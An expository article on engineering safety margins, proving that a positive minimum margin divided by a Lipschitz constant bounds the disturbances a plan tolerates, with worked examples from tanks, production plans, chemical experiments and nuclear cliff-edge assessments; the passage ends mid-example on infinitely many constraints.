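# Safety margins and bounded disturbances: when a positive minimum margin keeps a plan within its limits

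## What is a safety margin, and why should it protect against small disturbances?

A safety margin is the room between a plan, a design or the state of a system and a limit that it must not cross. Engineers leave this room in bridges, aircraft, reactors and power grids because the actual load, temperature or demand seldom equals the figure they designed for. If a plan meets all its requirements with room to spare, it should still meet them after a small enough change in circumstances. This has a very short proof if we also assume that the requirements do not respond too steeply to the change. The resulting theorem gives a size of change up to which no requirement can fail. Whether real disturbances stay below that size is an empirical question.

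*Definition of Generalized Concepts of Safety Margins* (2005), an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency technical note on nuclear plants, calls safety margin "a fuzzy term". Some analysts use it to mean the distance between a regulatory limit and the point at which a protective barrier fails. Others also include the distance between the plant's predicted behaviour and the regulatory limit. The theorem concerns the distance from a plan or state to whatever limit someone has set for it. It does not measure how much room the limit itself leaves before real damage.

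### Limits, margins and disturbances

A hot-water tank can illustrate the basic terms. The Washington State Legislature's *What requirements apply to water heater relief valves and safety devices?* requires a relief valve that starts to open at 150 pounds per square inch (psi), or at the tank's rated pressure if that is lower, and at a water temperature of no more than 210 °F. CSA Group's *ANSI Z21.22-2015 (R2020)/CSA 4.4-2015 (R2020)* (2015), a standard for such valves, has the same temperature limit, which it also gives as 99 °C. In this example, the tank has a rated pressure of at least 150 psi, and 210 °F and 150 psi are treated as limits that the water must not exceed.

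The state x of the tank is a pair of numbers, the temperature T and the pressure P. A constraint is a requirement of the form g(x) ≥ 0, so the tank has two:

g₁(x) = 210 − T ≥ 0 and g₂(x) = 150 − P ≥ 0.

A state that meets every constraint is feasible, and the set of all such states is the feasible set. The margin of a constraint at x is g(x). At 140 °F and 60 psi, the margins are 70 degrees and 90 psi. A margin of zero means the tank is exactly at its limit, and a negative margin is a violation. Lower limits fit the same form, so a requirement that the water be at least 120 °F becomes T − 120 ≥ 0. *Unified Diagnostics for Quantifying AC Operating-Point Robustness Under Injection and Topological Uncertainties* (2026), a paper on electric power grids, uses this convention and flips the sign for lower limits so that a positive margin always means the limit is met.

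The minimum margin is the smallest margin over all the constraints. It matters more than the average because one broken constraint makes a state infeasible, however large the other margins are. In nuclear design-basis analysis, where engineers check a plant against a fixed list of assumed accidents, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency likewise treats only the minimum margin as significant. Margins in different units, such as 70 degrees and 90 psi, cannot be compared directly, so measuring the size of the minimum margin requires choosing a common scale, for instance by counting one degree as equivalent to one psi. Its sign does not depend on that choice, because the minimum margin is positive exactly when every margin is positive.

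A disturbance is a change, and a norm is a rule for measuring its size. Suppose the water warms by 10 degrees while the pressure rises by 30 psi. Straight-line length, by Pythagoras, gives this disturbance a size of √(10² + 30²), or about 31.6. The largest-component norm gives it a size of 30. The disturbances of straight-line length up to r fill a disc (a ball, in more dimensions), while those with no component above r fill a square or box. Crespo, Giesy and Kenny (2006), in *Strict Constraint Feasibility in Analysis and Design of Uncertain Systems*, develop their methods for both shapes, and let the box have sides of different lengths so that it can describe quantities with very different uncertainties. Another way to handle such differences, which Bunin (2015) found to work well in *Constraint Back-Offs for Safe, Sufficient Excitation*, is to rescale every variable to run from 0 to 1 before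 drawing a ball.

The remaining term is the Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on steepness. A constraint g has Lipschitz constant L if moving x by a distance d never changes g by more than L times d:

|g(y) − g(x)| ≤ L‖y − x‖,

where ‖y − x‖ is the size of the move in the chosen norm. For the tank L is 1, since a one-degree rise costs one degree of margin. For a straight line such as 10 − 3x it is the slope without its sign, 3. For a smooth curve it is the steepest slope anywhere in the region of interest.

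### The basic theorem

Suppose that at a point x

1. every constraint has a margin of at least m, so g_i(x) ≥ m > 0 for each i, and
2. every constraint has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, with L > 0.

Then x + δ is feasible for every disturbance δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ m/L.

For the proof, take any one of the constraints and any disturbance of the permitted size. Then

g_i(x + δ) ≥ g_i(x) − |g_i(x + δ) − g_i(x)| ≥ m − L‖δ‖ ≥ m − L(m/L) = 0.

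The same chain works for every constraint, so all of them still hold.

The first inequality holds for any two numbers, because the new value cannot be lower than the old value minus the size of the change. The second uses both premises, since the old value is at least m and the change is at most L‖δ‖. The third uses the limit on the size of the disturbance. The first premise requires a positive margin on every constraint because a single zero margin makes the guaranteed radius m/L zero, and the theorem then covers no movement. If there is no Lipschitz constant, m/L is undefined and nothing limits how fast a disturbance can use up the margin.

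The second premise, the steepness limit, has to hold only within a distance m/L of x, because the proof compares g_i only at x and at points within that distance. For example, x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line, because it gets steeper without limit as x grows, but it has one on any bounded interval.

Bunin proves a local version of this kind and uses it to calculate the margin needed for a given radius. It applies to experiments on systems such as chemical reactors, where the experimenter learns how the process responds only by varying its controls, and must not cross a limit while doing so. Bunin first bounds how fast a constraint can change with each control separately. L is the square root of the sum of the squares of those bounds, and a margin of at least L times r keeps the entire ball of radius r feasible. If a reactor's temperature can change by at most 3 °C per unit of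 one control and 4 °C per unit of another, L is √(3² + 4²) = 5 °C per unit. An experimenter who wants to move the controls by up to 0.2 units in any direction therefore has to start at least 1 °C below the limit. Tightening a constraint in this way, from g(x) ≥ 0 to g(x) ≥ b, is called a back-off.

If the margin is too small for the ball, the experimenter can start from a safer point or shrink the ball. Shrinking the ball enough always works if the margin is positive, because the original steepness bound still holds on every smaller ball. The required back-off therefore falls in proportion to the radius until it is no larger than the margin.

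Crespo and colleagues prove that if finitely many continuous constraints all have positive margins at the nominal values of some uncertain parameters, then there is a ball of positive size around those values in which no constraint fails. This result doesn't require a numerical limit on how steeply the constraints change, but continuity alone doesn't determine whether the ball is a metre wide or a micron. A Lipschitz constant provides such a limit, so engineers can use it to calculate the size they need.

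### A worked example

Let a plan consist of two quantities, x₁ and x₂, subject to

10 − 3x₁ − 4x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0.

Suppose two products use 3 and 4 units of a material, and 10 units are in stock. The plan (1, 1) makes one of each product and uses 7 units, so the three margins are 3, 1 and 1, and the minimum margin is 1.

A disturbance (a, b) changes the first constraint by |3a + 4b|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which also underlies Bunin's formula, this change is at most √(3² + 4²) = 5 times the straight-line length of the disturbance, so the first constraint has Lipschitz constant 5. The other two have Lipschitz constant 1, since each changes as fast as its own variable. The largest of the three is 5, so the guaranteed radius is 1/5 = 0.2.

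The disturbance of length 0.2 that most reduces the material margin is (0.12, 0.16), which points straight at the limit in the direction (3, 4). It makes the plan use 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 more unit of material, leaving 2 to spare. Each of the other constraints loses at most 0.2 of its margin of 1. The plan therefore stays within every limit, with much of each margin left. The guaranteed radius is smaller than it needs to be because the calculation divided the smallest margin by the Lipschitz constant of a different constraint. Dividing each margin by its own Lipschitz constant and taking the smallest result gives a larger radius.

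The theorem gives a sufficient condition but not a necessary one, so a disturbance longer than 0.2 may or may not violate a limit. For example, the disturbances (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, −0.6) both have length of about 0.85, more than four times the guaranteed radius. The first takes the plan to (1.6, 1.6), which needs 11.2 units of material and exceeds the limit. The second takes it to (0.4, 0.4), which is feasible. Even a margin of zero need not mean that a violation is close. Crespo and colleagues give an example that, in the sign convention used here, is the constraint (p − 1)²(2 − p) ≥ 0. At p = 1 the margin is exactly zero, yet no violation occurs until p exceeds 2. They think such cases are unlikely in realistic engineering and assume that they do not occur.

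The theorem protects against every disturbance below 0.2, not only typical ones, and its proof doesn't use probability. Even an opponent who knows the plan and the constraints, and can choose any disturbance up to the guaranteed radius, cannot break a constraint. This is why the language of attack appears even in fields with no obvious attacker. *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible* (Chevalier and Wheeler, 2025) studies changes in electricity demand and calls the smallest harmful one an "adversarial attack", while noting that fluctuations in renewable power are not literally attacks. The drawback of such a strong guarantee is that it may protect against combinations of disturbances that would almost never occur.

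### What may change, and what survives

So far the disturbance has changed the plan itself, as when a worker or a machine carries out (1.1, 0.95) instead of (1, 1). Conditions can also change while the plan stays the same. *Post-Solve Robustness in Decision Engines* (Hu, 2026), a position paper on software that plans logistics, scheduling and energy supply, lists forecast errors, noise in execution and mismatch between model and reality as disturbances. A delivery route that was the best available when the software computed it may become impossible after a modest loss of vehicle capacity.

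The theorem covers such changes in the constraints' data if the data replace x as the variable. In the worked example, the data are the numbers 10, 3 and 4. With the plan fixed at (1, 1), the material margin is the first number minus the other two, which has Lipschitz constant √3 as a function of the three numbers. The margin of 3 therefore covers any change in the data whose straight-line length is at most 3/√3, about 1.73. The constraints x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 contain no uncertain data, so they don't affect this radius. The earlier radius of 0.2 applies to changes in the plan, so the two are not interchangeable. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) uses an argument of the same form for a planned trajectory. The trajectory stays fixed, the other input to the constraint may differ from its estimate by up to r in any component, and a margin of L times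 r is enough.

Errors in the constraint values are easier to handle because they require no smoothness. If a pressure gauge is accurate to within 5 psi and shows 10 psi of room, there is at least 5 psi of room. How abruptly the pressure responds to anything else doesn't matter, because only the reading has changed. In general, a margin larger than the greatest possible error is enough. When errors and displacements occur together, the required margins add, so a measured margin of e + Lr covers an error of up to e and a displacement of up to r. Where random noise has no firm upper limit, Bunin replaces the measured value with a pessimistic estimate that holds with high probability, so the guarantee also holds only with high probability.

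Hatano (2026), in *Distances on Finite Constraint Systems and LICQ Radii in Nonlinear Programming*, extends the point about values to changes in whole constraint functions. Hatano defines a distance between two systems of constraints, and a constant C such that a change of size d in the system alters each constraint's value at a given feasible point by at most C times d. If γ is the smallest positive margin at that point, any change smaller than γ/C leaves every constraint that had a positive margin strictly satisfied. This bound has the same form as m/L, with C in place of the steepness. It does not protect equality constraints. Requiring x₁ + x₂ to equal 2 amounts to two inequalities, x₁ + x₂ − 2 ≥ 0 and 2 − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, and any plan that satisfies both has zero margin in each.

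A disturbance may also act on a system's motion over time, like wind on an aircraft or a slow leak in the tank. The theorem then applies to the total displacement. A plan with a guaranteed radius of 0.2 will stay within its limits after four pushes of 0.05 in the same direction, but is not guaranteed to after a fifth.

Finally, "feasibility is preserved" can mean that this plan still meets every constraint, or merely that some plan does. The theorem uses the first meaning. In the worked example, suppose the stock of material falls from 10 units. The plan (1, 1) stays feasible for a loss of up to 3 units. After a loss of 5 it is infeasible, but (0.5, 0.5) is still feasible because it needs only 3.5 units. Some feasible plan exists for any loss up to 10, though at a loss of exactly 10 the only one is to make nothing.

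The relevant meaning depends on whether anyone can revise the plan after the disturbance arrives. Chevalier and Wheeler start from a fixed schedule of power generation, find the smallest change in demand that would use up each constraint's margin, and take the smallest of these changes. They treat the result as only a lower bound on the change that would leave the grid with no workable schedule, because in practice operators would adjust the generators. The term "radius of robust feasibility" has been used for both meanings. Hu uses it for the largest uncertainty under which a given solution remains feasible. *Calculating Radius of Robust Feasibility of Uncertain Linear Conic Programs* (2020) uses it for the largest ball of uncertainty for which at least one plan, not chosen in advance, satisfies the constraints in every case within the ball.

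## How large a disturbance does a given margin cover?

A margin of 3 units of material measures an amount of material, so to find how far a plan can move before it breaks a limit, we have to divide the margin by the rate at which movement uses it up. The basic theorem divides the smallest margin by the largest Lipschitz constant, which gives a crude answer. Treating each constraint separately gives a better answer, and an exact one for linear constraints.

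### Linear constraints

A linear constraint has the form g(x) = s − c·x ≥ 0, where c is the list of coefficients and c·x is the sum of each coefficient times its variable. In the running example, the material constraint has s = 10 and c = (3, 4). A disturbance δ lowers the margin g(x) by c·δ, which is at most ‖c‖‖δ‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So no disturbance shorter than g(x)/‖c‖ can use up the margin, but one of exactly that length in the direction of c will. The straight-line distance from x to the boundary is therefore g(x)/‖c‖.

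At (1, 1) the material margin is 3 and ‖c‖ is 5, so the material boundary is 3/5 = 0.6 away. The smallest disturbance that reaches it is (0.36, 0.48), which moves the plan to (1.36, 1.48) and uses all 10 units. The constraints x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 each have a margin of 1 and a coefficient vector of length 1, so their boundaries are 1 away. The true radius is the smallest of the three distances, 0.6, which is three times the radius the basic theorem guaranteed.

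The material constraint has the largest raw margin of the three but is the nearest to failure. When raw margins are in different units, their ranking depends on the choice of units. If the factory counted its material in tenths of a unit, the constraint would become 100 − 30x₁ − 40x₂ ≥ 0 and the margin would rise to 30, but the plan would be no safer. The length of the coefficient vector would also rise, to 50, so the margin divided by this length would still be 0.6. A margin divided by its constraint's Lipschitz constant is called a normalized margin. It has the units of the plan, so it can be compared with the normalized margin of any other constraint on that plan.

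Some constraints are already normalized. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, measure how robustly a small self-driving car obeys a constraint by how much its path would have to change to violate it. If the car's closest distance to a wall during a run is 1 metre, the run has a robustness of 1. Moving the car by a metre changes its distance from the wall by at most a metre, so the Lipschitz constant is 1 and the margin is a distance.

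### Curved constraints

For a nonlinear constraint, g(x)/L is in general only a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, because the slope along the way may be smaller than L. For example, the constraint 4 − x² ≥ 0 has a margin of 3 at x = 1, and the nearest boundary is one unit away at x = 2. The steepest slope between 0 and 2 is 4, so the guaranteed radius is 3/4.

The slope at x = 1 is 2. Dividing the margin by that slope would give a radius of 1.5, which is too large, because a disturbance of that size can reach x = 2.5, where the margin is 4 − 6.25 = −2.25. The constant has to hold over the whole ball of disturbances that the guarantee covers, which looks circular because the radius of that ball depends on the constant.

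The solution is to choose a trial radius R, find a constant L(R) that holds within a distance R of x, and take the smaller of R and g(x)/L(R) as the guaranteed radius. A disturbance of that size stays inside the ball where the constant holds and is too small to exhaust the margin. The result is therefore valid for any trial radius, although a poor choice gives a smaller guaranteed radius. In the example, L(R) is 2(1 + R). A trial radius of 0.5 guarantees 0.5, a trial radius of 1 guarantees 0.75, and a trial radius of 2 guarantees 0.5 again. The best choice is about 0.82, where R equals 3/L(R), which is still less than the true distance of 1.

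Curvature sometimes removes the circularity. In *Lipschitz Constants in Experimental Optimization*, Bunin and François (2016) derive bounds that use only the slope at the current point when the constraint curves the right way. In the convention used here, g must be convex, so its graph never falls below its tangent at x, and that tangent gives a lower bound on the margin everywhere else. For example, x² − 1 ≥ 0 has a margin of 3 and a slope of 4 at x = 2, which guarantees a radius of 0.75 without a search over a ball. Bunin and François had encountered a suitable relationship in a fuel-cell system, where power is a concave function of current, so a ceiling on power gives a convex constraint.

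Where no such shape is available, they recommend constants that hold only near the current operating point. A quantity proportional to 1/u, for example, becomes steeper without limit as u approaches zero. If the system never operates near zero, a constant large enough for that region makes the guaranteed radius needlessly small where the system does operate.

### The choice of norm

The radius of 0.6 is a limit on the straight-line length of the disturbance. If each of the two quantities may instead be off by up to ε, independently of the other, the worst case raises both by ε and uses 7ε more material. The margin of 3 therefore covers an ε of up to 3/7, or about 0.43. If the limit is on the sum of the sizes of the two changes, the worst case puts the whole change into the second product, which needs 4 units of material per unit made. The margin then covers a total change of up to 3/4. The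 other two constraints allow a change of 1 in each case, so they don't affect the result.

Both figures follow from the rule that the distance to a linear boundary is g(x) divided by the dual norm of c. The dual norm is the largest value that c·δ can take when δ has size 1.

| How the disturbance is measured | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Largest size covered at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest component | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.43 |
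| Straight-line length | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 0.6 |
| Sum of components | 4 | 0.75 |

The plan and the limit are the same in every row, so a radius means little until someone has said which norm it uses.

The same rule works for errors of unequal size. Crespo and colleagues divide each component of a disturbance by the half-width of its range and take the largest result. In one of their examples, the second quantity varies four times as widely as the first. With that ratio, errors of ε and 4ε in the running example can use as much as 3ε + 16ε = 19ε of material, so the plan can tolerate about 0.16 in the first quantity together with 0.63 in the second. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025), a paper on controllers that learn by trial and error, divides each component by its own scale before computing straight-line length.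 When x mixes temperatures with pressures, such scales still have to be chosen even if the margins are normalized.

The choice matters more as the number of variables grows. If each of d components changes by ε, the straight-line length of the disturbance is √(dε²) = ε√d. The factor √d is about 1.4 with two components, but 100 with 10,000. An error of 0.01 in every entry of a 10,000-entry schedule therefore has length 1, and a guaranteed radius of 0.6 in straight-line length covers an error of only 0.006 in every entry at once.

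That conversion can give a radius that is far too small. If a constraint involves only one of the 10,000 entries, with a coefficient of 1 and a margin of 0.6, then every entry can be off by 0.6 without breaking the constraint, because errors in the other 9,999 don't affect it. The factor √d is exact only when all the coefficients have the same size, so it is better to compute the dual norm for the kind of disturbance one expects than to convert a radius from one norm to another.

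### The best-protected plan

Exact distances make it possible to search for the plan with the most room around it. This is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the feasible set, and its name is the Chebyshev centre. A ball of radius r around x fits if each constraint has a margin of at least r times the length of its coefficient vector. In the running example, the task is to make r as large as possible subject to

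10 − 3x₁ − 4x₂ ≥ 5r, x₁ ≥ r and x₂ ≥ r.

Everything here is linear in x₁, x₂ and r, so this is a linear program. Standard software solves such problems even with many thousands of variables, but this one is small enough to solve by hand. Since x₁ and x₂ are both at least r, the first condition requires 10 ≥ 3r + 4r + 5r = 12r, so r cannot exceed 5/6. The plan (5/6, 5/6) achieves this radius, about 0.83, compared with 0.6 at (1, 1).

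Maximizing the raw minimum margin gives a very different plan, (1.25, 1.25), where all three margins equal 1.25. But the material boundary is only 1.25/5 = 0.25 away. Moving from (1, 1) to (1.25, 1.25) raises the minimum margin by a quarter and cuts the radius by more than half. An engineer who wants protection from disturbances to the plan should therefore normalize the margins before maximizing the smallest of them.

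The best plan also depends on the norm. If each component may move independently, the 5 in the first condition becomes 7, and the Chebyshev centre moves to (5/7, 5/7). These calculations don't account for the plan's purpose. A factory would make fewer products at the Chebyshev centre than at (1, 1), and it may not want to give them up.

### Parametric safety margins

Crespo and colleagues, writing for NASA, developed a similar measure for designs with nonlinear constraints and uncertain parameters, such as a spacecraft's mass. Their parametric safety margin is the distance from the parameters' nominal values to the nearest values at which a constraint is about to fail. An optimization program searches for these values separately for each constraint, and the shortest distance is the margin. A design is robust to a ball of parameter values around the nominal ones if the ball's radius is no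 larger than this margin.

The calculation uses no Lipschitz constant, so if the search finds the nearest boundary point, the result is the true distance rather than a cautious lower bound. If the program settles on a farther point, the result overstates how safe the design is. The authors accept that their results are only as verifiable as the program's convergence to the global optimum. With a Lipschitz bound, a valid constant that is larger than necessary only understates the distance.

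In a test of the method on an invented problem with two design variables, two uncertain parameters and three constraints, the best design tolerated any parameter change of length below 0.53. Designs far inside the feasible set were not always more robust than designs near its edge. For example, the design (−2.25, −2.4) had a much larger parametric safety margin than (−1, −1), although it was much closer to a limit on the design variables. Distance to the edge measures how far the design can change while the parameters stay fixed, so it need not indicate how much parameter change a fixed design can tolerate.

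The best design also depended on the assumed shape of the uncertainty. It was (−1.65, −0.33) for a circle and (0.72, 0.63) for a rectangle in which the second parameter varied four times as much as the first. For other shapes, the method encloses the uncertainty in a circle or rectangle and protects against the larger set. This is safe but can exclude robust designs. When a triangle was enclosed in a circle, the method missed a whole group of designs that appeared from sampling to be robust against the triangle.

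### Back-offs and the gaps between checks

Bunin's back-off formula comes from fitting a ball inside a larger safe region. Let κᵢ bound how steeply a constraint changes with the i-th control. *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility and Optimality of Real-Time Optimization Schemes* (Bunin, François and Bonvin, 2013) proves, by changing the controls one at a time, that a move δ uses up at most κ₁|δ₁| + κ₂|δ₂| + … of the margin. The points reachable without this total exceeding the margin form the larger safe region, which Bunin calls the Lipschitz polytope.

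For the material constraint at (1, 1), the polytope is the diamond 3|δ₁| + 4|δ₂| ≤ 3, which extends 1 unit either way along the first axis and 0.75 along the second. The largest circle that fits inside it has radius 0.6. Some moves outside the circle are still in the diamond, such as (0.9, 0), which uses 2.7 more units of material and is safe. The back-off is the margin at which a ball of the desired radius just fits inside the polytope.

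The diamond is still smaller than it needs to be, because it is calculated as if every change used up margin. But making less of the first product saves material. Bunin and François therefore use separate upper and lower bounds on each slope. In a reactor with a heating jacket, for instance, a hotter jacket can be expected to make the reactor hotter and never cooler. Cooling the jacket then cannot push the reactor over an upper temperature limit, so the calculation doesn't need to reserve any margin for it.

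Their simulated gold extraction process had to recover at least 75% of the gold. To learn how the process responded, the algorithm ran trial experiments around each main one, changing one of two controls at a time by 5% of its range. With a Lipschitz constant of 4 in scaled units, the back-off was 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, or 0.8 percentage points of recovery. The main experiments therefore had to recover at least 75.8%. All of them did, and all the trials around them stayed above 75%.

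A margin can also protect points that nobody has checked. A program that plans a robot's path typically tests only a list of waypoints, so the path could clip an obstacle between two of them. Zhang, Li and da Silva (2026), in *Latent Barrier Steering*, show how large a buffer prevents this. If neighbouring waypoints are at most ℓ apart, every point on the straight line between them is within ℓ/2 of one end. If the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, it falls by at most Lℓ/2 between that end and the point. A margin of Lℓ/2 at every waypoint therefore keeps the whole path feasible. For example, if the waypoints are 10 centimetres apart and the constraint measures the distance to an obstacle, L is 1 and the buffer is 5 centimetres. Placing the waypoints twice as densely halves the required buffer.

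The guarantee covers only the planned path. In the paper's tests with a robot arm, the plan described the motion of the arm's tip, so the guarantee did not cover errors in following the plan or collisions involving the rest of the arm.

The argument extends from paths to whole regions. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes guarantees that combine a Lipschitz constant L with the covering radius of a set of samples, which is the greatest distance from any point in the region to its nearest sample. If every sample has a margin of at least L times the covering radius, no point in the region violates the limit. The survey contrasts this with statistical guarantees, which allow some violations. The difficulty is that the number of samples needed grows quickly with dimension. A grid with spacing 0.1 has 121 points on a unit square, but about 26 billion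 on a unit cube in ten dimensions.

### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

If a constraint is a known formula, its constant can be calculated as the largest slope over the ball, or a safe upper bound on that slope. Many constraints, though, are physical responses that engineers know only through experiments. Bunin and François write that no method can rigorously guarantee a correct constant for these. If the constant is too small, the guarantee fails. If it is far too large, the back-off may be impossible to meet or the process may have to move in tiny steps. Bunin and François suggest starting from physical laws where these are well established. In an earlier paper, Bunin writes that an approximate model can also help, by giving the largest slope over all plausible values of its parameters.

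The obvious way to estimate the Lipschitz constant from data is to take every pair of tested points, divide the difference in the constraint's value by the distance between the points, and keep the largest slope. Without noise, this slope cannot exceed the true Lipschitz constant, but it can easily be too low. Suppose that a machine is tested at two speeds and vibrates equally at both, but vibrates dangerously in a narrow band of speeds between them. The largest sampled slope is then zero, which, taken at face value, would imply that no change of speed could make the vibration dangerous.

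Noise can also push a sampled slope above the true constant. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) corrects for this by subtracting twice the greatest measurement error from the difference in values and adding twice the greatest input error to the distance between inputs. If two readings differ by 5, each is accurate to within 0.5, and the inputs are exactly 2 apart, the corrected slope is (5 − 1)/2 = 2. The correction stops noise from inflating the estimate, but it doesn't prevent the estimate from being too low, which is the error that can make a safety margin inadequate. The paper argues that with enough data, the estimate will be close to the true constant with high probability.

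Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, explains that sampling alone cannot give an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The constant is the steepest slope over the entire space, and an unsampled part could always contain a steeper slope than any in the sampled part. Samples can give a lower bound at a chosen level of confidence. Keslin uses the smallest constant for which some function fits the noisy measurements acceptably well, and proves that this estimate approaches the true constant as the number of sampled points grows. Demanding a closer fit raises the estimate, which makes it more likely to be at least as large as the true constant but does not guarantee it.

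Other methods rely on stronger assumptions. One, which Wood and Zhang published in 1996, uses the statistics of extremes. As *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes it, the analyst draws a batch of pairs, records the largest slope and repeats this many times. The analyst then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to the recorded values and uses that upper end as the estimate. The estimate can exceed every slope in the data, but it depends on the largest slopes following such a distribution.

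*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* estimates Lipschitz constants from the largest slopes on a finite grid. It relies on an earlier result that these slopes yield upper bounds, at a stated confidence, if the data are dense enough. The chance that an estimate is too low adds to the other chances of failure, so a 1% chance of this lowers a guarantee's confidence from 95% to 94%. Dense data are harder to get with more variables, and *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) shows that estimating the constant becomes harder as the dimension grows, whatever the function.

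Some papers assume a known Lipschitz constant. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) does so, allowing the constant to be larger than necessary, and calls the assumption reasonable because many methods exist for estimating one from data. The theorem is sound under that assumption. But if the constant is estimated from finitely many samples, it is not itself guaranteed to be valid, so "deterministic" describes only the step from the constant to the safety guarantee.

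Bunin's practical compromise for experiments is an algorithm that estimates each slope from trials near the current point, then adds six standard deviations of the estimate. Three are for measurement noise and three are in case the constraint is steeper around the next point. The algorithm never violated a constraint in three simulated chemical processes. A different program, which combines prior knowledge, models and data, generally did well in tests but occasionally broke limits.

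Trials that are closer together give a noisier slope, because the same measurement error is divided by a smaller distance. With two controls, each tested in both directions, the noise allowance adds six standard deviations of measurement noise to the back-off, however small the ball is. Shrinking the ball therefore no longer brings the required back-off down to zero. An experimenter whose margin is smaller than the noise allowance has to find a safer starting point or measure more precisely.

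## When does a positive margin guarantee nothing?

A plan can meet every constraint with a large margin and still violate one after an arbitrarily small disturbance. The basic theorem excludes this by assuming that one Lipschitz constant works for all the constraints. Without such a constant, there may be no safe radius, or there may be one that nobody can calculate from the margin. The guarantee fails for equality constraints because they never have a positive margin. Engineers can also misjudge a margin by changing one quantity at a time when real disturbances change several.

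### Steep constraints and jumps

If finitely many continuous constraints all have positive margins at x, some ball around x is feasible. Continuity gives each constraint a positive radius within which it holds, and because there are finitely many constraints, the smallest radius is also positive. But that radius can be arbitrarily small. For example, the constraint 1 − kx ≥ 0 has a margin of 1 at x = 0 for every positive k, but it fails once x exceeds 1/k. Without knowing k, we cannot tell from the margin whether a disturbance of one millionth is safe.

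Some continuous constraints have no Lipschitz constant near their boundary. Let g(x) = √x for x ≥ 0 and −√|x| for x < 0, so the constraint g(x) ≥ 0 holds when x ≥ 0. The slope at x > 0 is 1/(2√x), which grows without limit as x approaches zero, so no constant L is large enough. A plan with margin m is only m² from the boundary. A margin of 0.1 corresponds to a distance of 0.01, and a margin of 0.01 to a distance of 0.0001.

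A weaker smoothness condition still guarantees a radius here. This function never changes by more than √2 times the square root of the distance moved, so a margin of m guarantees a radius of m²/2, half the true distance to the boundary. Any known cap on how much g can change over a given distance would also work, provided the cap shrinks to zero as the distance does. The difficulty comes from how the constraint is written, so it is simpler still to rewrite it as x ≥ 0, which allows exactly the same plans and has a margin equal to the distance to the boundary.

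If g has a jump, even the weaker condition fails. Suppose g(x) is M when x is at least zero and −1 when x is negative. At x = 0.001 the margin is M, but any move to the left longer than 0.001 breaks the constraint. At x = 0 every move to the left breaks it. Making M larger doesn't help, because g equals M however close x is to the edge.

### Cliff edges at nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators call the practical version of this a cliff-edge effect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety glossary defines it as severely abnormal conditions that result from "an abrupt transition from one status of a facility to another" after a small change in a parameter or input. The agency's design rules require that a small deviation in a plant parameter does not cause a cliff-edge effect.

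FANC's *"Belgian Stress tests" specifications* (2011), which Belgium's nuclear regulator issued for the safety reviews that followed the Fukushima accident in Japan, give two examples. One is a flood that overtops a protective dike and starts to fill the plant. The other is the moment the batteries run out during a station blackout, in which a plant has lost both its outside power supply and its backup generators.

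Suppose a dike is 5 metres high and the room behind it, which houses the emergency generators, may hold at most 10 centimetres of water. The room is dry whether the river stands at 1 metre or 4.9 metres, so the margin is the full 10 centimetres in both cases. At 5.1 metres, water pours over the dike and may fill the room. A real room takes time to fill, so the constraint is extremely steep rather than discontinuous. Even so, the depth of water in the room gives no warning of the flood, whereas the river's distance below the top of the dike does.

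WENRA's *Guidance Document Issue TU* (2020) measures margins in terms of the hazard. WENRA, an association of Western European nuclear regulators, starts from the design-basis event, which is the flood, earthquake or other hazard that the plant's design must withstand. The margin to the cliff edge is the difference between that event and one at which the plant can no longer ensure its fundamental safety functions, such as cooling the fuel. Engineers can express the difference in physical units, as a ratio or as a gap between the frequencies of the two events. In physical units it is a distance to the boundary, like the parametric safety margin of Crespo and colleagues, so it needs no Lipschitz constant, although someone still has to find the cliff edge.

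WENRA prefers that engineers estimate the severity at which the safety functions fail. To do this, they work out how severe an event each item of equipment that the functions depend on can withstand. A line of protection fails when its weakest item fails, but the plant keeps working as long as one line does, so the strongest line sets the limit for the plant. Suppose that one cooling line has a pump that fails in a 6-metre flood and switchgear that fails at 5 metres, while a second line has a pump that fails at 7 metres and switchgear that fails at 5.5. The lines fail at 5 and 5.5 metres, so the plant loses cooling at 5.5. If the design flood is 4.5 metres, the margin is 1 metre. Taking the minimum over all four items would give half a metre, because it treats every item as indispensable.

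Where the edge is hard to locate, WENRA allows engineers to choose a load above the design basis and prove that the safety functions survive it. The IAEA describes such a check for earthquakes in a 2016 technical document on applying its design rules. In countries with low to medium seismic activity, the practice is to require that the reactor core escapes damage at about 1.5 times the design earthquake. A pass at one load covers smaller loads only if they are all less harmful. That is plausible for floods but less obvious for earthquakes, because a single number for severity leaves out the frequencies at which the ground shakes.

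The Belgian stress tests used the first approach. Operators had to estimate how strong an earthquake would make severe fuel damage unavoidable, how high a flood the plant could withstand, and which buildings would flood first. For a loss of power, they had to state the margin as a length of time, giving how long the batteries would last and how long the site could protect its fuel without outside help. They had to assume that no heavy equipment could reach the site for 72 hours and no light portable equipment for 24. They also had to assume that the protective measures failed one after another, however unlikely that was, and to suggest changes that would remove each cliff edge.

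ENSREG (2012), the group of European nuclear regulators that oversaw the peer review of the national stress tests, reported that cliff edges and margins beyond the design basis were difficult to assess. National approaches to natural hazards also differed significantly, and the reviewers recommended that WENRA develop guidance.

### Infinitely many constraints

Continuity guarantees some safe radius only when the number of constraints is finite. Consider the constraints

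g_n(x) = 1 − n|x| ≥ 0, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

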